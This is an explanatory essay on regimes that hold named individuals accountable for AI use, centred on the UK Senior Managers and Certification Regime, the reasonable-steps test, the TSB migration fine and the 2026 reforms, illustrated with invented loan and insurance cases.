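# Holding named individuals accountable for AI use in firms and government agencies

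## What it means to name an accountable person, and why regulators do it

Some laws and official policies require an organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to assign responsibility for it to an identified person or post. Such rules form a named accountability regime. The UK has had one for banks since 2016, and it covers AI because banks now use AI in activities their senior managers are responsible for. In the United States, each covered federal agency must designate a Chief AI Officer. In the European Union, organisations that use AI for certain sensitive purposes must assign people to oversee it. These rules are meant to give someone a reason, and sometimes the means, to keep AI under control, but an organisation can also name someone without changing who controls it.

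### A wrongly refused loan

An invented case shows why it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision made with AI. A bank buys an AI system to score applications for personal loans. A nurse with a clean repayment record applies for a car loan, and the system refuses her because an old address file links her to a previous tenant's unpaid debts. A clerk who has about two minutes for each refusal sees a low score without reasons and confirms it. When the nurse complains, everyone involved gives an account that may be true. The vendor says its model worked correctly on the data the bank supplied. The data team says it delivered the address file that the credit department asked for. The head of credit says they approved the system based on the vendor's test results and never looked at a refusal. The clerk says overturning a score required a supervisor's signature.

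The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the idea to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum (2022), updates it for machine learning. One group turns a business problem into something a model can learn, such as sorting loan applications. Other people choose the data, pick a type of model, train many versions and select the one that scores best on some measure, and still others monitor it in use. Any of these steps can introduce an error. Many builders also start from a model that another company trained, which involved many people too. Cooper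 and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing the resulting harms as a solvable technical problem.

For the bank, much of this happens before the system arrives. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' components rather than from any one supplier's decision, and may appear only once the customer uses the system. It proposes keeping the regulated user as the main responsible party while giving suppliers a share of responsibility that reflects their knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a further gap in the EU's AI Act. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, often rely on outside tools whose makers fall outside the Act's main regulatory categories. Naming someone inside the bank does not help close that gap unless the bank's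 contracts give that person some power over the suppliers.

### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" loosely, as a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The relationship counts as accountability if consequences are possible, even if none follow in a given case.

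By this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. If the head of credit sends the board a quarterly report on the loan system and nobody ever questions it, she has done little more than inform the board. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control in general. An order or a budget can direct conduct in advance, while accountability concerns what someone has already done. It still affects future conduct, because an executive who expects questions about wrongly refused loans has a reason to look for such loans.

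Bovens describes four ways to assign accountability when many people contributed to a result. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head on everyone's behalf, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each person in proportion to their own contribution. Named accountability regimes tend to combine these approaches. They select a person by post, much as a minister answers for a department, and the more developed ones then judge that person on their own conduct.

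Acting against the organisation alone is simpler, and bank regulators tried it on a large scale. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that the world's largest financial institutions paid around $394 billion in fines between 2009 and 2020. Shareholders bore the cost, and executives could agree to a settlement more easily when nobody held them personally responsible. Regulators struggled to show which executive was to blame, because responsibility in a large bank is spread over several levels and boards decide collectively.

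Thompson makes a more general case for naming people in advance. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he argues that holding only the organisation responsible leaves its members either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. He would instead designate overseers, who answer for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure. Thompson argues that this requires new offices with precisely defined duties, rather than an extra line in existing job descriptions. The overseers also need independence and information, and they should not have conflicting tasks. The US agency for offshore drilling had such a conflict before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, when it was both promoting the industry and policing it.

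Thompson's evidence for this proposal is illustrative and comes from inquiries into the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the oil spill and the financial crisis. The two oversight bodies he discusses most favourably fared poorly in Congress, where a bill to extend citizens' councils on oil drilling beyond Alaska failed and a board to assign credit-rating agencies was dropped from the final law. He also recognises that naming someone can hinder an inquiry. In 1980 he described a ritual in which a leader accepts "full responsibility", gains standing by doing so and suffers little, while the search for what other officials did stops.

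### Doing, deciding, answering and paying

The loan case involves four easily confused relations to a decision. The clerk and the data team do the work. The head of credit has the right to decide whether the bank uses the system. The accountable person is whoever must explain the refusals to a forum such as the regulator, and that may be a different executive. A person or company is legally liable if the law can make them pay compensation or bear a penalty. The nurse would ordinarily bring her claim against the bank, and the clerk would not have to pay her. One person may stand in several of these relations, but a rule that establishes one does not establish the others. For example, making the head of credit answerable for the loan system does not give her the right to alter the vendor's model.

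Philosophers disagree about whether people can fairly be held accountable for things they did not do. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes two views. On the stricter one, people must be responsible for a state of affairs before they can be held accountable for it. On Nissenbaum's more permissive view, a person may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Cooper and colleagues note that institutions choose accountable people for their place in a hierarchy, their ability to explain or their ability to pay, and not only for having caused harm. Regimes that name an accountable person have to start from the permissive view, because they choose the person before anything has gone wrong. The stricter view applies when regulators decide on punishment. Thompson gives a practical reason for this: penalties lose their effect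 as incentives if they fall on people who could not reasonably have thought themselves responsible.

A person can hold the right to make a decision without controlling the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A manager who may overrule a proposal but knows far less about it than the person proposing it will often approve it, and an overloaded manager will do so more often. This can be sensible, since a badly informed manager who chose alone might choose worse. In the loan case, the head of credit has formal authority over the system, but much of the real authority lies with the people at the vendor who built the scoring model and with whoever at the bank set the cutoff score for refusing applicants. To regain real authority,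 she would need information about how the system behaves, time to study it, the skill to understand it and a way to change or stop the system.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the term "nominal responsibility" for formal responsibility without authority over the decision or system in question. It is one of 20 conditions that defeat accountability for AI, a list they developed from 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Nominal responsibility appears in only three coded passages from the publications and three from the interviews, compared with 25 and 23 for the spreading of responsibility within an organisation. Nguyen and colleagues treat these counts as a measure of how well their material supports a theme, not how common the condition is, so their study doesn't show how many accountable people are in this position.

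### The parts of a regime

Any named accountability regime has to settle six matters, even if it settles some of them by silence.

- Naming: who chooses the person, whether the rules attach to an individual or to a post, and whether an outside authority must approve the choice.
- Scope: what the person answers for. This could be a single AI system, all the AI in an organisation, or a line of business in which AI happens to be at work.
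- The standard of conduct: whether the person answers for any bad result, or only for failing to act as a competent holder of the post would have acted.
- Powers and resources: what the person may see, alter, forbid and halt, and the staff, time and money available for doing so.
- Records: the documents that show who held which responsibility on a given date, and what that person knew and did.
- Sanctions: what can happen to the person, from a poor appraisal to a fine or a ban from the industry, and who can impose it.

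Oliveira and colleagues found most of these parts in the dedicated regimes for banks in Australia, Singapore and the UK. All three regimes focus on senior executives, require a written statement of each one's responsibilities and a map of responsibilities across the firm, and excuse an executive who took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Oliveira and colleagues do not list powers and resources among the core features, probably because these regimes name people at the top of a bank, whom everyone assumes to have power already. That assumption is weaker for AI bought from a vendor, and weaker still when the accountable person is a middle manager or a clerk.

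### Three schemes

The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) in response to the 2008 banking crisis and the scandals that followed. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that top bankers had "dodged accountability" by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and the government endorsed its main findings. The regime names senior managers, who hold designated functions such as chief executive or chief risk officer and currently need a regulator's approval before they take up the post. Below them, the firm must certify each year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as widely credited with making firms safer, though the authority is one of the two regulators that run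 it. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents to a consultation called the certificate a formality. The government plans legislation to lighten the regime while keeping individual accountability.

Executive policy created the role of Chief AI Officer in US federal agencies. President Biden's executive order on AI called for these officers in October 2023, the White House budget office defined the role in 2024, and the Trump administration kept it in a new memorandum in April 2025. Each agency has one, a senior official who leads both its use and its governance of AI. That includes what the policy calls high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The officer therefore has to promote AI while guarding against its risks, which is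 close to the combination of duties that Thompson warned about in the drilling agency.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grew out of product-safety law, which requires makers of goods such as machinery and toys to show that they are safe before selling them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not say how senior they must be. In the loan case, the overseer could be the clerk or her supervisor, several levels below anyone the SMCR would treat as a senior manager. The bank itself is responsible for assigning the overseer and can be fined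 under the Act if it fails to do so.

### Telling control from a name

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these people has real authority. It is more useful to ask whether the person can learn what a particular system does, including the cases it gets wrong, change it or make the supplier change it, keep it out of use or reject a single result, and stop it once it is running. It also matters whether the person faces any consequences for failing to do these things when he or she could have.

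The answers can differ for the same person. The bank's head of credit could have turned down the loan system when the vendor offered it. She can probably stop it now, provided the bank still has enough staff to assess applications by hand. She has not learned what the system does, because nobody sends her the loan refusals and she has not asked for them. She needs the vendor to change the model and the data team to correct the address file. Whether she faces consequences for not asking depends on whether a forum questions her about it and can act on her reply.

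## How UK financial firms divide responsibility for AI among senior managers

At a UK bank, several executives might have to answer for a loan-scoring system like the one that refused the nurse, but none would hold a post created for AI. The SMCR makes senior managers responsible for particular functions and areas of business, so responsibility for AI depends on where the firm uses it. Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and some investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms across the industry treat customers and behave in markets. Banks and insurers answer to both.

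### How a firm allocates responsibility

The regulators keep a numbered list of senior management functions. The chief risk function is SMF4, for example, and the chief operations function, which normally includes technology, is SMF24. For each function that applies to it, a firm chooses a person, assesses whether they are fit for the job and asks the regulators for approval. The regulators have three months to decide, though the FCA settled 94.7% of recent applications within two, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). When a post falls vacant unexpectedly, a stand-in can do the job without approval, as long as the firm applies for approval within 12 weeks.

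The firm must then assign each prescribed responsibility to a senior manager. These responsibilities are specific duties on another of the regulators' lists, such as compliance with the rules on holding clients' assets. The FCA's main test for choosing the manager is whether he or she is the most senior person managing that area.

Prescribed responsibilities do not cover everything a firm does. Banks, insurers and the larger firms that the FCA classes as "enhanced" must also give at least one senior manager overall responsibility for each activity, business area and management function. An executive who runs such an area but holds no other senior management function can take SMF18, a catch-all function.

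Firms record the division of responsibilities in two kinds of document. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the firm submits with the application for approval and updates when the manager's duties change. The firm also draws up a management responsibilities map, which shows how the duties fit together and who reports to whom. Supervisors can compare the map with the statements to look for areas that have no owner, or two owners who each think the other is in charge.

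Each year, firms also certify some staff below the senior managers. These staff perform about 261,000 certification functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). A data scientist who maintains a loan model needs a certificate only if the job falls under one of these functions.

### The debate on an AI function

*DP5/22*, a 2022 discussion paper issued jointly by the Bank of England and the FCA, acknowledged that the SMCR had no dedicated function for AI and described which existing roles cover it. The holder of SMF24 is responsible for technology systems, the holder of SMF4 for the firm's risk controls, and the senior manager in charge of each business area for the AI used there. At the nurse's bank, the chief operating officer would be responsible for operating the loan model, the chief risk officer for the controls around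 it, and the head of lending for how it treats applicants.

This reasoning does not fully apply to the smaller firms that the FCA classes as "core" or "limited scope". They have neither an SMF4 nor an SMF24, and they are exempt from the requirement to make a senior manager responsible for every activity. The rules therefore do not guarantee that a senior manager's duties cover each use of AI at a small mortgage broker, for example.

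The regulators asked whether the regime needed a new function or prescribed responsibility for AI. They suggested that AI was perhaps not yet widespread or important enough in finance to justify one, but an expert forum they had convened reported that firms were unsure how to split responsibility for it. The regulators also cited guidance from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which suggests that designated senior managers should oversee AI from development through to monitoring.

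The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises the 54 responses. Most respondents did not think a prescribed responsibility for AI would help. Several said AI had too many uses within a firm, or that existing responsibilities and statements could cover it. Many wanted managers in each business area to remain accountable, and some objected that the regulators would be singling out a technology. Two warned the duty would probably go to the chief operations officer and overburden them. Supporters thought a prescribed responsibility would give someone an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously, and two of them saw value in a single point of contact for regulators.

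The majority view calls for some caution because banks and industry bodies made up more than two-fifths of the respondents, and a new responsibility would have exposed their own executives or members to sanctions. Most respondents also said that firms' existing governance was sufficient or that firms were already adapting it. But several asked the regulators to clarify who in a firm is accountable for the outcome of an AI application, which suggests that existing governance had not settled the question for everyone.

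The objection about AI's many uses is stronger. An executive for AI would answer for lending decisions, insurance claims and fraud checks in departments that other people run, and could have formal authority over those departments but little real authority. Some respondents favoured a central function or committee to approve and oversee AI across the firm, which a firm can combine with accountability in each business area. A prescribed responsibility limited to central work, such as keeping a list of AI systems and setting the conditions for approving them, might avoid the problem because the managers who run each business would remain accountable for the results.

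The regulators have kept to their position, telling the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms did not need a dedicated AI function, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee's January 2026 report found significant AI adoption, particularly among insurers and international banks, so doubts about the scale of AI use can hardly justify that position any longer. The industry has not pressed for change either. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes that no response to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance argued for a different accountability model.

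More recent statements from the FCA also build on the existing allocation of responsibility. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), described the publication as help with applying the existing framework. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

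Most firms using AI named three or more people or bodies as accountable for it in a survey of UK financial services that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. The survey found that 75% of responding firms used AI. Of these, 84% reported having a person accountable for their AI framework, and 72% said that executive leaders were accountable for particular uses of AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding, largely because other companies had built the models. The firms were describing themselves to their own regulators, so the figures on accountability may be too high. They also don't show how many of the accountable people had AI in a statement of responsibilities.

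### Two existing links between models and people

The PRA already asks some banks for something close to the narrower duty. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, covers the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. Its definition of a model includes any quantitative method that applies statistical, mathematical or similar techniques to turn input data into output, so a loan-scoring system would ordinarily qualify. When the principles were still in draft, the Bank of England said they would apply to AI models and to models bought from vendors.

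A bank should keep an inventory of its models and sort them into tiers by risk. According to the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, its board should approve a model risk policy and appoint an accountable individual to implement the model risk framework. Under SS1/23, the bank should allocate responsibility for that framework to the most appropriate senior manager or managers. Such a manager is accountable for whether the bank lists, tests and reviews its models properly, while the head of lending remains accountable for how a particular model affects applicants.

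The PRA's *PS6/23* limits the statement to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which excludes many smaller banks. According to Financial Institutions News, the principles also do not apply to insurers or credit unions.

The other link comes from share and currency trading, where a faulty program can place thousands of unwanted orders before anyone notices. The FCA has a certification function for algorithmic trading, which the Bank of England describes as covering three kinds of staff:

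- people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm
- people who approve changes to one
- people who have significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of algorithms, or who decide whether they comply with the firm's obligations.

These people work more closely with the software than a chief operations officer does, and their approval is required at points where refusing it has an effect. The regulators also expect firms that use algorithmic trading to have a "kill switch" for halting an algorithm. In 2022 the regulators suggested a similar certification function for AI as one way to ensure that staff were competent. At the nurse's bank, it could have covered whoever approved the scoring model and whoever later changed the cutoff score. The bank would have had to identify these people, but that would not have guaranteed a good decision, because firms judge for themselves whether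 their certified staff are fit.

### An insurer's claims tool

Neither of these links helps with AI that handles insurance claims, so an insurer has to allocate responsibility for it through its managers' statements. Suppose a home insurer buys a tool that reads claim forms and photographs of damage. The tool pays small claims automatically, rejects some and sends the rest to staff. Three senior managers are involved: the chief operations officer (SMF24), the chief risk officer (SMF4) and the head of claims (SMF18). Their statements might need entries like these.

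| Senior manager | Entry in the statement of responsibilities | What the manager might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operations officer | Runs the tool and manages the supplier; records every version in use; makes sure staff can switch it off and process claims by hand | The head of claims checks whether a new version changes decisions |
| Chief risk officer | Sets limits on wrongful rejections; arranges independent tests before launch and after any change that could affect decisions; reports breaches to the board | The operations team tests every update |
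| Head of claims | Decides which claims the tool may settle alone; has staff review a sample of rejections each week; approves changes that affect decisions and suspends the tool if claimants suffer | The tests have shown that the tool is fair, and technology is another department's job |

Now suppose the statements mention only "technology", "risk controls" and "claims". In March the supplier updates the part of the tool that reads photographs, and the tool starts to classify fresh storm damage as old wear. The operations team confirms that the new version runs without crashing. The risk team tested the original version and treats the update as routine maintenance. The head of claims sees that the tool is settling claims faster and at lower cost, and does not look at the rejections. For three months the insurer wrongly refuses claims for damaged roofs, although each manager can name a colleague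 who seemed to be checking the tool's decisions.

Nobody at the insurer did the checking because the managers in charge of claims, IT and risk each thought someone else was doing it. The insurer would still have executives to answer for this. Addleshaw Goddard uses insurance claims as an example of an area where the senior manager could be responsible for outcomes that AI helps to produce. The law firm also thinks it unlikely that one senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The regulators could therefore question all three managers and consider whether each had taken reasonable steps.

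More precise entries would make that mistake less likely, but they also depend on arrangements outside the statements, such as the contract with the supplier. If the supplier can update the tool without notice, the head of claims cannot approve the change beforehand. The contract would need to require notice and let the insurer keep the old version while its staff test the new one.

### The 2026 reforms

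The government and the two regulators want their reforms to halve the SMCR's burden on firms. The first phase took effect in April and July 2026 through the FCA's policy statement and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026). Some of the changes could make the allocation of responsibilities clearer. For example, the FCA added guidance on which senior managers should hold which prescribed responsibilities and when a firm may split a responsibility between several people.

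Other changes give the regulators less up-to-date information. Firms used to submit changes to statements and maps as they occurred. They can now wait up to six months and, if they make several changes in that time, send only the latest version. Suppose the insurer moves responsibility for the claims tool from operations to claims in January and back again in May. Its next submission could omit the months in which the head of claims was in charge, and a supervisor would have to ask for the firm's records to find out. The FCA reports that some respondents to the consultation preferred the old system because they feared that statements and maps would stop matching.

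The FCA also raised certain financial thresholds for "enhanced" firms by 30% to reflect inflation. A firm that falls below them can leave this category, in which firms must make a senior manager responsible for every activity. Banks and insurers supervised by the PRA must still do this whatever their size.

The larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. Simmons & Simmons explain that it would remove the certification regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute. The regulators could then set their own requirements in these areas. They could also let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. Parliament had not yet passed the Bill in early November (Salem and Borley, 2026, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*).

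On 22 October the regulators began consulting on how they would use these powers. They propose to end formal certification and to replace approval with notification for some senior management functions at banks, insurers and enhanced firms. The FCA estimates that the proposals would cut firms' annual costs of complying with the regime by about 53%, or £229.9 million, according to EconoTimes. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects the changes to take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the Bill. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance businesses at Lloyd's of London, wants the regulators to move faster.

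The reforms keep senior managers answerable for their areas but loosen the checks and records that support this accountability. Most responses to the government's consultation favoured taking certification out of statute. The UK government acknowledges that a small minority said certification supports a culture of individual accountability below senior level. One effect on AI would be that people who approve trading algorithms would no longer be certified, unless the regulators replace certification with something similar. Firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent, but they would no longer do so under the certification model, which the regulators once considered extending to AI.

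Fewer approvals would also give the regulators fewer chances to question candidates before they start work. In 2022, the regulators suggested adding questions about AI to their interviews for senior posts. Simmons & Simmons see a case for moving SMF18 to notification because firms use it as a catch-all. In the claims example, the manager closest to the customers holds that function. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that notification could let unsuitable people into senior jobs. Firms would still have to vet their candidates, and managers appointed by notification would face the same conduct rules as approved ones.

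The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but cites firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards. That makes the statements of responsibilities more important, because they show what each manager has agreed to answer for. If the Bill passes, the regulators will decide what these statements contain and when firms must submit them. They could then require an entry for every AI system that makes decisions about customers, without creating a new post.

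## What a UK senior manager must do about AI: the reasonable-steps test

Regulators use a firm's statements of responsibilities to identify which senior manager to question when its AI harms customers. They can find that manager guilty of misconduct only if they show that the manager personally fell short, usually by failing to take reasonable steps, meaning those they could fairly expect from someone in that post. The nearest precedent for applying this test to AI is a fine over a bank's move to a new IT platform.

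### Two routes to a finding

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 places a duty of responsibility on senior managers. To punish someone under it, a regulator must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the person was, at that time, a senior manager responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that a regulator could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

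The version of this duty that Parliament passed in 2013 required the managers of banks to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

The second route is the regulators' own conduct rules. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and compliant with regulatory requirements. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and oversee that person's work. The regulator must again prove its case, but it need not prove that the firm also broke a rule. Suppose the head of claims at the home insurer never looked at the claims tool's rejections, and a colleague happened to spot the fault before any claimant lost money. The FCA might find no breach by the insurer, and so have no case under the duty of responsibility, but it could still argue that the head of claims had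 not kept the department under control.

Under both routes the regulator must show that its version is more likely than not to be true, and a manager who disputes the result can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh. The FCA says in its guidance on the duty of responsibility that it will consider what a competent manager in the same post would have done at the time, without hindsight, and what the manager ought to have known. The head of credit at the nurse's bank therefore could not defend herself simply by saying that she had never seen a wrongful refusal, because she could have asked for a sample of refusals.

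### The TSB migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems owned by its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, and that December TSB decided to move to a new platform based on Sabadell's own. It hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to design, build, test and run the platform. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had headed one of these subsidiaries before he joined the bank. The details of the case come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023). Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the regulator's account.

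There was little doubt that Abarca was the person to hold responsible. He held the catch-all function SMF18, and his statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology, its plans for keeping IT running through a disruption, and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible under the PRA's outsourcing rules for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank's operations and harm customers.

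TSB had warnings well before the move. It had planned the move for November 2017, but the work ran late and Abarca played a large part in the decision to postpone. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, moved to the new platform early and developed faults that took too long to fix. In October 2017 the chief risk officer told the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand the full risk in the services SABIS would provide. SABIS was relying on 85 other companies, and TSB had no direct contracts with those delivering the work.

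On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca in response to a request for comfort that the platform would meet the agreed levels of service. SABIS reported on the tests it had done and wrote of the few that remained, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It also said that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed in writing that they were ready. SABIS had asked for these confirmations only the day before, and TSB did not receive copies at the time. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the four mentioned outstanding tasks or tests.

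The PRA described the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". SABIS could honestly expect the remaining tests to go well, but that expectation was not evidence that the platform would cope with millions of customers.

On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. In a single paragraph, he stated that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation was reliable. The attestation went into a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers. SABIS finished the outstanding tests the day Abarca signed, but he had not asked for an updated letter.

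TSB moved its customers from the Lloyds platform to new systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. TSB did not resolve all the problems until December. The data had transferred correctly, and the faults were mainly in the configuration, capacity and coding of the new systems. Returning to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible after the move.

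The PRA found that Abarca had broken the conduct rule on compliance because he did not take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB met the outsourcing rules. He relied on SABIS's letter without investigating or challenging it, and he did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its subcontractors' claims. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the faults in the early services. The subcontractors worked under contracts that complied with the PRA's rules, but this was not enough.

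TSB had formal governance for the migration. An independent risk team and internal auditors reviewed it, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. The PRA accepted that Abarca and TSB had always intended to migrate only when the bank was ready, and it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. But the board relied on him to vouch for SABIS, and he had too little evidence to do so. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

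The fine started at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620 in April 2023. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

### What the case implies for a vendor's assurances

Suppose the loan-scoring vendor had written to the head of credit that its model performed well on industry data and that it was confident of similar results at her bank. The first claim is about other lenders' applicants, and the second is an expectation, like much of SABIS's letter. By the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, she would need further evidence before approving the system, such as test results on the bank's own past applicants and a list of the tests the vendor had not finished. She would also need to tell whoever gave the final approval about any gaps in this evidence. If a trial at a few branches then produced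 wrongful refusals, she would have to reassess the vendor before extending the system to the rest.

Many AI vendors build their products on another company's model. A vendor that merely repeats that company's claims about safety or accuracy is in much the same position as SABIS was with its subcontractors. The bank can ask what the vendor checked itself, but it may not get a useful answer. TSB and SABIS belonged to the same group, and Abarca had worked there, so he was better placed to demand evidence than most customers of a large AI developer. The PRA says senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". A manager who cannot get the evidence can still have her own staff test the tool, limit it to low-risk cases or refuse to buy it.

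The comparison is weaker in other ways. TSB's customers noticed within hours that they could not reach their accounts, whereas a wrongful loan refusal looks like any other refusal to everyone at the bank. TSB also faced a single decision on one date, while a loan model keeps making decisions for years as its applicants change and the vendor updates it. Checks after the launch may therefore matter more than any letter before it.

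The finding against Abarca depended on the PRA's outsourcing rules, which do not cover every firm. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators' existing outsourcing requirements also apply to AI that vendors supply, and that the PRA's model risk principles apply directly to the largest banks. The FCA has no equivalent principles for the firms it supervises alone, although Addleshaw Goddard says the FCA expects similar rigour under its general governance rules. A senior manager at a mortgage broker has the same personal exposure as one at a bank but less written guidance on what counts as a reasonable step.

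When the evidence was written also matters. In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with the chief risk officers of 21 firms. According to Addleshaw Goddard, its message was that a firm should decide how much AI risk it will accept before it deploys a system, instead of writing a justification afterwards.

### The dispute before the Treasury Committee

A manager can demand test results, but the developers of some AI models cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. During the Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in financial services, Innovate Finance, which represents UK financial technology companies, argued that such models conflict with a senior manager's duty to understand the risks in their area. David Geale of the FCA replied that not understanding a system is no defence. Other witnesses reported that firms were holding back from AI because their managers feared personal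 liability for something they could not explain.

Geale's answer creates the right incentives. If ignorance excused a manager, the safest course would be to buy the most opaque model available and ask no questions about it. But his answer leaves open how much understanding is enough. The TSB case is a partial guide, because the PRA criticised Abarca for vouching for the supplier without enough evidence, not for failing to understand the platform's code. By analogy, the head of credit might meet the test if she knew how often the loan model was wrong, which applicants its mistakes harmed and when it had last changed, even if nobody could trace how it produced a particular score.

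That would not settle every case. Addleshaw Goddard suggest that a bank should ask whether it can explain to a customer why it declined them, and an error rate would not explain why the nurse was refused. For decisions like this one, Innovate Finance's objection is strong, and a manager may have to choose a simpler model or leave the decision to staff.

The evidence for a chilling effect is weaker. It comes largely from an industry with an interest in lighter rules, and three-quarters of firms in the regulators' 2024 survey were already using AI. Fear of liability could still be discouraging particular uses, especially those that let an AI system act alone, and overall adoption figures would not show this. The regime is also meant to produce some hesitation. A manager who delays a lending model because nobody has tested it on the bank's own customers is taking a reasonable step.

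The committee published its report on 20 January 2026 and concluded that the regulators were not doing enough. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what the SMCR requires of senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee can only recommend such changes. The regulators replied in April that they still considered the existing rules adequate. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and the Treasury promised further guidance but no new AI-specific rules.

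TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from a body that represents the financial industry, describes a disagreement among the body's members over how much guidance they wanted. Some wanted the FCA to publish examples showing how the rules apply to particular uses of AI. Others feared that such examples would become rules in practice. Their fear is understandable, since a regulator that has published an example of good practice will probably ask managers who depart from it to explain why.

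### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to consider how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. He received 140 written submissions for *The Mills Review* (2026), and many firms wanted to know how they could comply with the senior managers regime as they automated more of their work.

Mills sorts uses of AI by the role left to the person, drawing on a scale that Feng and colleagues proposed for AI agents in 2025. He assesses how well the senior managers regime would work at each stage.

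| Human role | Who does what | Mills's assessment of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool for a defined task | Works effectively, because people directly oversee the task |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | Works effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | Works effectively, but people may need to challenge what the AI recommends |
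| Approver | The AI prepares actions and the person authorises them | More complex, because the process is harder to oversee |
| Observer | The AI acts within set limits and the person monitors the results | Under pressure, because firms may struggle to show that anyone has meaningful control |

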